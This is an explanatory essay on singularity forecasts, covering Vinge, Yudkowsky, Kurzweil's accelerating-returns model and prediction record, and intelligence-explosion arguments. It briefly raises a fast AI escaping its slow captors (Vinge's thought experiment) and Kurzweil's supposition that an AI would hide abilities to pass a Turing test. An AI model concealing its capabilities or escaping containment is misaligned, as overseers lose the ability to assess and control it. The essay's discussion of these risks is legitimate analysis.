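# Singularity forecasts and the fear of an augmented human elite

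## What the singularity is and who the Singularitarians are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Writers on the subject usually mean a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. It could be a computer, a person with an altered brain, or a person and a machine working as one. Singularitarians expect a singularity, think it can be good, and act to bring it about safely. Many of them hope to take part in it by merging with machines. Since the early 1990s, that hope has come with the worry that the first people to augment themselves would form an elite able to dominate everyone else.

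### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without bound. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam made the earliest known use of the word for technology in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

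This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation, though people often quote it as von Neumann's own. It is unclear which of the two chose the word "singularity". In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence directly follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, and the passage does not mention machine intelligence. This makes it poor evidence of what von Neumann expected, though it is still good evidence of the word's age.

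I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, brought the ultraintelligent machine into the idea of a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964), published in 1965, defined it as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is work of that kind, so Good expected it to design better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. Most of the paper concerns memory and meaning in neural networks, but it opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and put the machine's value at a million times that, a "megakeynes". But he warned that this value could be positive or negative,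 because the human race might become redundant.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. He recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed use in this sense listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. There he compared the coming transition to the center of a black hole, which nobody outside can see. Writing partly as a novelist, he complained that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

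The fuller statement came ten years later, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the event by its cause, the creation of entities more intelligent than humans. Without that, he thought, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches. He saw four routes to it:

- Computers may "wake up" with superhuman intelligence.
- A large computer network, together with the people who use it, may wake up as a single superhuman entity.
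- Interfaces between people and computers may grow so intimate that the users themselves reasonably count as superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Of Vinge's routes to the singularity, only a computer that wakes up would be a separate machine mind. He grouped networks and human-computer interfaces under intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with tools, networks, implants or biology. He thought amplification was very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He had hoped it would also be safer but was not convinced, and one reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create an elite.

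Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising something of the kind for thirty years. Good, whom Vinge quotes, had thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. Vinge's dates rest largely on the growth of computing power, on which every route except biology depends. At a workshop that the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines ran in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which would have left the machines of the day short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would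 level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come. Even with the hardware in place, he expected many false starts in writing the software. He continued to take the possibility of failure seriously, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk on what happens if there is no singularity.

### The fast dog

Vinge also divided superhuman intelligence into two kinds. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. To show that even this would be hard to contain, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One of the captors' days would feel like more than 2,700 years to the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out.

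Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely how it would differ. He illustrated the idea by asking whether a dog whose mind ran fast enough to get through a thousand years of "doggy living" would arrive at a single human insight. If it would not, then speed alone does not turn one kind of mind into another, and a person who merely thinks faster may compare to a strongly superhuman mind roughly as the fast dog compares to a person. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind. His own hints about the strong kind mostly concern communication. They include minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and selves that copy, merge, and grow or shrink to fit a problem.

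The example is less decisive than it looks. Dogs do not write down what they learn or build on the work of earlier dogs. People do, so a thousand years of fast human thinking might go a great deal further than a thousand years of fast dog. Vinge allowed in an aside that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then speeded up might be another matter, which suggests that speed counts for a lot once the mind has the right structure. Whether the human mind already has it is an open question, and the dog cannot settle it. (The aside is missing from *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version that Vinge published later that year.)

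### Three schools

Others soon used the word differently. *The Singularity*, written by transhumanists for the Transhuman Page, gives two definitions because, according to the article, the term has no clear one. The first is a time when change outruns anything people can now imagine, and the second is the time when technology develops fastest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, tried to sort out the confusion in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. He distinguished three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

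| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
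| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make minds smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superintelligence before physical limits stop it | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims are compatible, and Vinge's 1993 essay relies on all three. He uses the trend in hardware to date the event, expects a runaway once it starts, and says he cannot foresee what comes after. The strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster extends that curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of computing in 2099. A strong believer in the event horizon would call the forecast worthless, since it amounts to guessing what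 minds smarter than the forecaster will do. A strong believer in the explosion would call it much too slow, because the engineers who kept the curve going thought at the speed of neurons, while their successors would think at the speed of transistors. The strong horizon and explosion claims also contradict each other, because saying that intelligence will surge until it nears the limits of physics is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

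Of the three, the strong horizon claim seems the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky explained it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a poor player who cannot guess any of its moves can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win. Forecasting who would hold power after a singularity is more like predicting the winner than the moves, so the horizon does not rule it out.

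Yudkowsky's plea for clear usage has had little effect. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, which is very different from Vinge's idea of a point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

### From believer to activist

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the singularity. He was an Extropian, part of a circle of technological optimists who wanted to overcome human limits and live indefinitely. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, Yudkowsky asked Plus for ownership of the word when he decided to build a movement, and Plus agreed. The movement's mailing list started in March 1999. Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians*, excluded futurist debate and limited members to practical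 work on reaching the singularity "as fast as possible".

On 1 January 2000, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Believing that a Singularity was possible, or even probable, was no longer enough. Yudkowsky also required that it have a natural, technological cause, which excluded anyone hoping to bring it about by ritual.

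Another of Yudkowsky's requirements, which he called globalism, concerns the fear of an elite. He imagined a woman who wants to be the first person to become a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would), and who expects the first to win everything and exclude the rest of humanity. Although she is trying to cause a singularity, he called her a posthumanist rather than a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is no libertarian. He also thought she was mistaken about the facts, because forces on that scale would affect all humans alike, like a tidal wave crossing a pond. He gave little argument for this beyond the image. His definition limits who may be called a Singularitarian, but it doesn't stop people from pursuing private ambitions.

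The surviving text of the *Principles* is a revision from April 2001, when Yudkowsky was partway through changing his mind. He still wrote that humanity's best chance lay in creating the singularity as fast as possible. He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had promised to spend his life making the singularity happen. Part of his early confidence came from a moral argument. He reasoned that a superintelligence would probably discover true moral values if they exist, and that building one could do no wrong if they don't. In the 2001 revision he wrote that he had been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical", but that things had since become more complicated.

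That same year, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) turned the complication into two research questions: whether a new mind would be benevolent, and what design would make it so. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, defined a singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life, a definition that requires no action. He could define the singularity itself just as loosely. In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) described a world in which people live as long as they choose and wrote that its arrival "is, in essence, the Singularity", although medicine might in principle deliver long lives without any superhuman mind. steven0461, Trenor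 and Kaj_Sotala (2013) observe in *Singularitarianism* that later users of the label often did not have Yudkowsky's principles in mind. Some apply it to anybody who predicts a singularity.

### Transhumanists, and people who only expect powerful AI

Yudkowsky traced the movement's intellectual heritage to transhumanism and the Extropians, and outsiders often confuse them. The philosopher Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, kept a lexicon of the circle's terms. More (2001) defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies of life whose adherents seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits, using science and technology and guided by "life-promoting values". He defined a posthuman as a person of unprecedented physical, intellectual and psychological capacity, potentially immortal, and a transhuman as someone actively preparing to become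 one. Many writers now use "posthuman" more widely, for any being that is descended from or made by humans, and whose abilities exceed the present human range so far that it may no longer count as human, which can include an AI.

A transhumanist may want longer lives and better memories without expecting a singularity, and may be content if these come slowly, over centuries. A Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense may put all his effort into creating a machine mind rather than altering human beings. Kurzweil is both, which helps explain why people confuse the two. Transhumanism has also been the easier label to accept. Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) prefers it and notes that few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians.

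The British futurist David Wood has the word "Singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he explains the term through his views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. He holds that AGI is possible and could arrive within a few decades. He also thinks it would fundamentally change human existence and be very hard to control, and that the outcome could be deeply harmful or profoundly good. Wood rejects the young Yudkowsky's hope that superintelligence would bring superior ethics. He points out that clever people are not reliably good, and that an AGI might reach moral conclusions that give humans about as much weight as builders give to ants.

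Wood's list consists entirely of beliefs about AI, and a person could hold all of them and still conclude that nobody should build AGI. That person would not be a Singularitarian under the 2000 definition, which requires believing that greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and working to bring it about.

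## Forecasts from accelerating trends

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster of the accelerating-change school. He forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, the two dates that people most often associate with the idea. He bases both forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a claim about the history of technology that he supports with many graphs and a small mathematical model.

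### The law, step by step

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the law at length. An evolutionary process uses the best methods of one stage to build the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so each stage arrives sooner than the one before. The speed or cost-effectiveness of the results grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. As the process becomes more useful, people put more money into it, and the growth rate itself rises. Any single method, or "paradigm", eventually reaches its limits, but growth continues because another method replaces it.

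Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and puts both on one timeline. The first cells took billions of years, the animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by 2001 a major shift took only a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That is roughly the sum of ten years at twice the 2001 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. He argued that people overlook the acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

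Kurzweil's best data came from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers, the earliest built long before the integrated circuits that Moore's law describes. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

### The model

The equations are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions:

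V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

More knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows like money at compound interest, at a rate proportional to the amount already there:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge doubles at a fixed interval, and so does computing power. To get faster growth, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which he assumes also grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on the total amount of computing, which is power per dollar times the number of dollars, so dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is one exponential inside another:

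W = W₀exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This is double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. (W₀ is now only a constant of scale.)

Neither curve becomes infinite at any date, because that would take stronger feedback. If dW/dt = W², then W = 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at time T. The same happens with any power of W above 1. Kurzweil works through these cases and rejects them, because matter and energy appear to be finite and because his data fit a double exponential. His forecast therefore contains no mathematical singularity, and 2045 is the year when the curve passes a threshold he chose. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he describes "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence.

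Kurzweil's model has two weaknesses. It assumes that knowledge about computers comes from computers, but mechanical calculators did very little of the work of designing better calculators in 1900, when his curve was already rising. He also calls it conservative to assume that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, since separate innovations multiply each other's effects. If computing power rises more than proportionally, as this implies, the exponent goes above 1 and the model produces the infinity that he rejects.

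### Where 2045 comes from

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's forecast from his estimate that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would then match the combined capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil thinks this would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity, which he places in the mid-2040s. By then he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and each year's new computing to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

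AI Impacts saw no clear reason for choosing a billion. The number might be an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened, but it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough.

The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s means one roughly every five months. In 2024 Kurzweil put the actual doubling time at about sixteen months. At that pace thirty doublings take forty years, which would move the threshold to the 2070s unless spending rose enormously. (Even the formula in his own 2005 appendix gives 2049 for the $1,000 machine.)

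### The dates he still defends

Kurzweil has kept 2045 but now describes it mainly as a merger of people with AI. His 2024 timetable has three main steps:

- **2029:** An AI passes a demanding Turing test, holding a conversation by text that judges cannot tell from a human's. He first predicted this in 1999, and has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. He expects such an AI to be far ahead of the best humans in most fields, so it would have to hide some of its abilities to pass.
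- **The 2030s:** People connect the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud, and the nonbiological part of their minds comes to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.
- **2045:** People have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

The size of the final gain varies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, has him promising a billionfold increase in "effective intelligence".

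He was still making these forecasts in 2026. According to a Hungarian news report from September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he stood by his 2029 forecast and expected human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045. In November, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described AI as something people had made to expand who they are and said, without giving dates, that the expansion would be exponential.

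### How his earlier predictions did

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009, and counts of how many came true vary widely. In January 2010 he wrote that he had made 108 and that 102 were entirely or essentially correct. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147, of which 115 were entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total, a figure he repeated to Fortune (2017), where he also said he had been wrong to predict self-driving cars by 2009.

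In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the book's predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers worked separately through the website Youtopia.

| Who counted | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 86% | 2% |
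| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |

The remaining predictions were partly right or impossible to decide. His 1999 predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers later graded them, about half of the ratings were plainly "false".

Much of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads the predictions. Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it came true a few years late, reasoning that he was forecasting decades. He also reads his own wording loosely, counting iPods pinned to blouses toward his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. The science journalist John Rennie objected to this in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil had defended his claim that three-dimensional chips were common in 2009, but Rennie cited a market survey that expected them to make up only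 about 6 percent of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie's best example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If Kurzweil only meant that phones and other small devices would take over their functions, such devices were already on sale at the time.

The graders also split the text differently, so one book can be counted as 108, 147 or 172 predictions. In one passage, intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, but local roads are still mostly conventional. A grader who treats this as two predictions will mark the first false and the second true, although hardly anyone would have doubted the second. A grader who requires every part of a prediction to hold will give a much lower score, and one reader who did so put it at 10 to 20 percent. The volunteers may also have made mistakes, for instance by not knowing about products that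 existed but had few buyers.

The volunteers' figures seem much closer to the truth than Kurzweil's, since he was grading his own predictions. But 30 percent could still be a good result for specific predictions made ten years ahead. This is hard to judge because nobody graded a comparable set by other forecasters from 1999 in the same way. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

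### Flattening curves and chosen data

A common objection is that exponential growth always ends. Rabbits that reach a new country multiply until they run short of food, and their numbers trace an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve. He thinks the pressure to replace a method builds as it nears its limit, and a new S-curve then begins. This had happened four times in computing by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. He accepts that physics sets a final limit. In 2001 he placed it beyond this century, and in 2010 he placed it late in this century, which is still well after 2045.

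Four successful replacements are some evidence for a fifth, but don't guarantee it will come on time. So far, though, the pessimists have done worse than Kurzweil. The economist John Quiggin noted in a 2005 review that the chip industry's plans allowed for perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power (reposted October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*; Quiggin, 2026). By Kurzweil's 2024 count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Some of the difference arises because Quiggin was writing about chips, while Kurzweil counts calculations per dollar. Silicon was still dominant, so the trend had continued without the nanotubes.

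Critics also say that Kurzweil chooses which points to plot on his graphs. This is a serious problem for the long timeline from cells to the World Wide Web, because "progress" has no unit and anyone listing the great events of history will remember more of the recent ones. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, which showed a similar acceleration. But the people who compiled those lists were all looking back from the present, so they could share the same bias.

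The computing data are better because the curve can be checked against later machines. The formula in the 2005 appendix implies that computing per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil's own figure is 11,200-fold growth, about a twentieth of that. This is still very fast, and fits a steady exponential that doubles every sixteen months. But the doubling time was about a year when he wrote the appendix, and his theory implies that it should have become shorter. Computing has therefore fit a simple exponential well, but not the double exponential that he needs for a billionfold jump by 2045.

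### Software and biology

Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that fast hardware alone does not produce a mind. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan the human brain in detail and copy its design, and he expected tiny robots in the brain's capillaries to be able to do this by 2030. He argued that scanning resolution and brain data were doubling about every year, so understanding would keep up. AI Impacts points out that he never measured in years how this progress compared with the hardware trend, and that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was among those who disputed it.

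The 2001 essay also suggested that networks might learn language by reading, and predicted that computers would read and understand text on their own by the 2010s. Large language models such as GPT-4 learned in roughly this way, a few years later than predicted. The critics were right to doubt that brain scanning would produce the software in time, but this is now a weak objection to the 2029 forecast because the software was developed another way.

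Progress in biology has been slower than in computing. In his 2005 review, Quiggin argued that rapid progress was mostly confined to computing and the internet. Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He also thought recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Kurzweil answers that his law covers only information technologies, and that biology became an information technology when scientists learned to read the genome. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent. But cheap sequencing is only an input to medicine, and treatments still have to work in human bodies.

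His forecasts about aging show the difference. In 2001 he expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports his latest date as around 2032, about 21 years later than he expected 25 years ago. Most of the research is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies.

This matters more for the 2045 forecast than for the 2029 one. A merger needs safe, high-capacity connections to living tissue, whereas an AI can pass a conversation test without being connected to a brain. Success with the 2029 forecast would be little evidence that the 2045 forecast is right.

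### Is it a religion?

The science journalist John Horgan has called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He helped spread the mocking phrase "the rapture for nerds", which he credited to the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. Kurzweil's predictions do resemble religious ones. He promises a transformation within the lifetime of many of his readers and an escape from death by aging. In the last of his six epochs of history, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computers.

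Kurzweil gives a more practical account of how he came to these ideas. He says he noticed that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and began collecting data on technology to time his own. Neither his motives nor the resemblance to religion can show whether the forecasts are true, because people can hope for something for religious reasons and still be right about when it will happen.

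The criticism is stronger when it concerns how Kurzweil defends his forecasts. Rennie thought many of them had so many loopholes that they were close to unfalsifiable, and *THE PROPHET*, a review in The New Republic, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". The 2029 forecast largely avoids this problem because he and Kapor wrote down rules and bet money on the result. The problem remains for the 2045 forecast, since it is unclear what measurement could show that someone's intelligence had grown a millionfold.

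## Forecasts from machines that improve themselves

Kurzweil dates the singularity by extending trends in what people have built. The intelligence-explosion school instead relies on a feedback loop in which machines do the research that improves machines, so progress no longer depends on how fast people think. Forecasting from this loop requires knowing when AI will take over the research and how much each improvement will speed up the next. Little data on either existed until 2026, when the leading AI companies began to release some.

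### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines than people can, and those machines to design even better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good's definition of the machine almost implies the first improvement, but it doesn't imply the later ones. A machine might design a slightly better successor, but the next improvement might be much harder for that successor to make. The process could then stop after a few rounds.

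The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, gave a more careful version in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. It has three premises:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an ordinary human, absent defeaters.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI above the human level, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

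Chalmers defined superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His timescales were loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

He gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too.

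The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Brain emulation may have the same problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Training neural networks, the method behind current AI, is clearly extendible. Companies have made better models for years by adding computing power and improving the algorithms.

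The argument depends most on its third premise, which requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 25 generations the latest is more than ten times as intelligent as the designers of the first. But if each gain is only half the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point, even if the improvements go on forever.

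These percentages assume a scale for measuring intelligence, and nobody has one. Chalmers therefore restated the argument in terms of any capacity that helps a system create successors with more of the same capacity. This avoids the measurement problem but creates another, because AI could become extremely good at designing AI without improving as much at medicine or politics.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create better ones. Chalmers's examples were disasters, disinclination (the people or machines able to build a successor may not want to) and active prevention. Allowing for defeaters makes his argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. If governments banned advanced AI tomorrow and the ban held, all three of his premises could still be true. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would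 be surprised to see it within thirty years.

### The returns model

Later forecasters replaced "intelligence" with quantities they could try to measure. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let R be all the research anyone has done on it so far. Suppose S doubles r times whenever R doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast:

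S ∝ R^r

dR/dt ∝ S

Each doubling of S now requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, but the AI doing that research is twice as productive. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

| r | Next three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
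| 1.2 | 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 24, 48, 96 | About 1,000 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and with r = 2 an infinite number of them would fit into about 41 months. This is the same runaway equation that Kurzweil considered and rejected, with r as the exponent. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving but more and more slowly, even though AI is doing all the work.

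The model leaves out a great deal. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not supply them. Training a large model can take months, which limits how short each round can be. The value of r must also fall eventually, because every task has a best possible program that nobody can improve on. The model assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers, and it does not account for any decision to slow down. S measures the quality of software, so one cannot infer from even an enormous rise in S how quickly the AI could cure a disease or build a factory.

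### Software, chips and factories

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguished three kinds of explosion in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They differ in how much of the work of making AI has been handed to AI:

- **Software:** AI improves algorithms, training methods and data while the number and quality of chips stay the same. This could begin first, because a company can start using new code almost at once.
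- **Chip technology:** AI also designs better chips. This takes longer, since manufacturers have to adapt their factories before anyone can use a new design.
- **Full stack:** AI and robots also build the factories and equipment that make the chips. This is the slowest to start because it involves physical construction across many industries.

The larger loops are easier to sustain. If r for software is 0.8, a software explosion dies out, but more and better chips would add to the research effort and could raise the combined return above 1. The authors also expected a software explosion to put power in fewer hands, since it could happen inside one company.

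Estimates of r vary widely. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, while estimates for other kinds of software have been above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 0.6 times as long. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

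AI software has always improved while researchers' supply of chips was growing, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from better ideas and how much came from having more computers to test them on. A median of 1.2 is also so close to 1 that a modest error would change the answer from an explosion to a slowdown.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote the most detailed critique, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He could accept that AI might overtake people, but he argued against the claim that self-improving AI would soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than them. He thought this claim was extraordinary because it required such rapid growth to continue for so long, and that its supporters had offered too little evidence for it.

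One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it had in 1971. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty.

The returns model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since each doubling needs more research than the last when r is finite. Between 1971 and 2014, the density of transistors on chips doubled more than twenty times while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives a high r of roughly 5. AI software may not have a similar r, and chip research depends on expensive laboratories as well as thought. But the chip figures show that ideas can get much harder to find and still come quickly enough for an explosion, provided the number of researchers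 grows with the quality of what they produce.

Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. If experiments take up half the time of a research project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. Researchers can avoid some of this delay by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. A common way to account for both the bottleneck and these workarounds is to assume that progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for experiments. Ten times as much labor with the same compute then gives about 3.5 times as much progress. Unlike the earlier example, this formula sets no limit on the speedup, so it may overestimate progress at very high speeds, when researchers have already cut every experiment they can do without.

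He also pointed to physical limits. Transistors are now so small that manufacturers are running out of atoms to remove, and computing takes energy and capital. Growth has to stop somewhere, but it is harder to tell whether it would stop before or after superintelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that current AI is far from the limit of efficiency.

Finally, Thorstad argued that more computing power yields disappointing gains in intelligence. In chess and Go, steady improvement has required exponentially growing amounts of computation. Part of this comes from the scoring, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether that counts as exponential growth in intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined,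 which is a good reason to look at how fast research is going.

### What METR found at Anthropic

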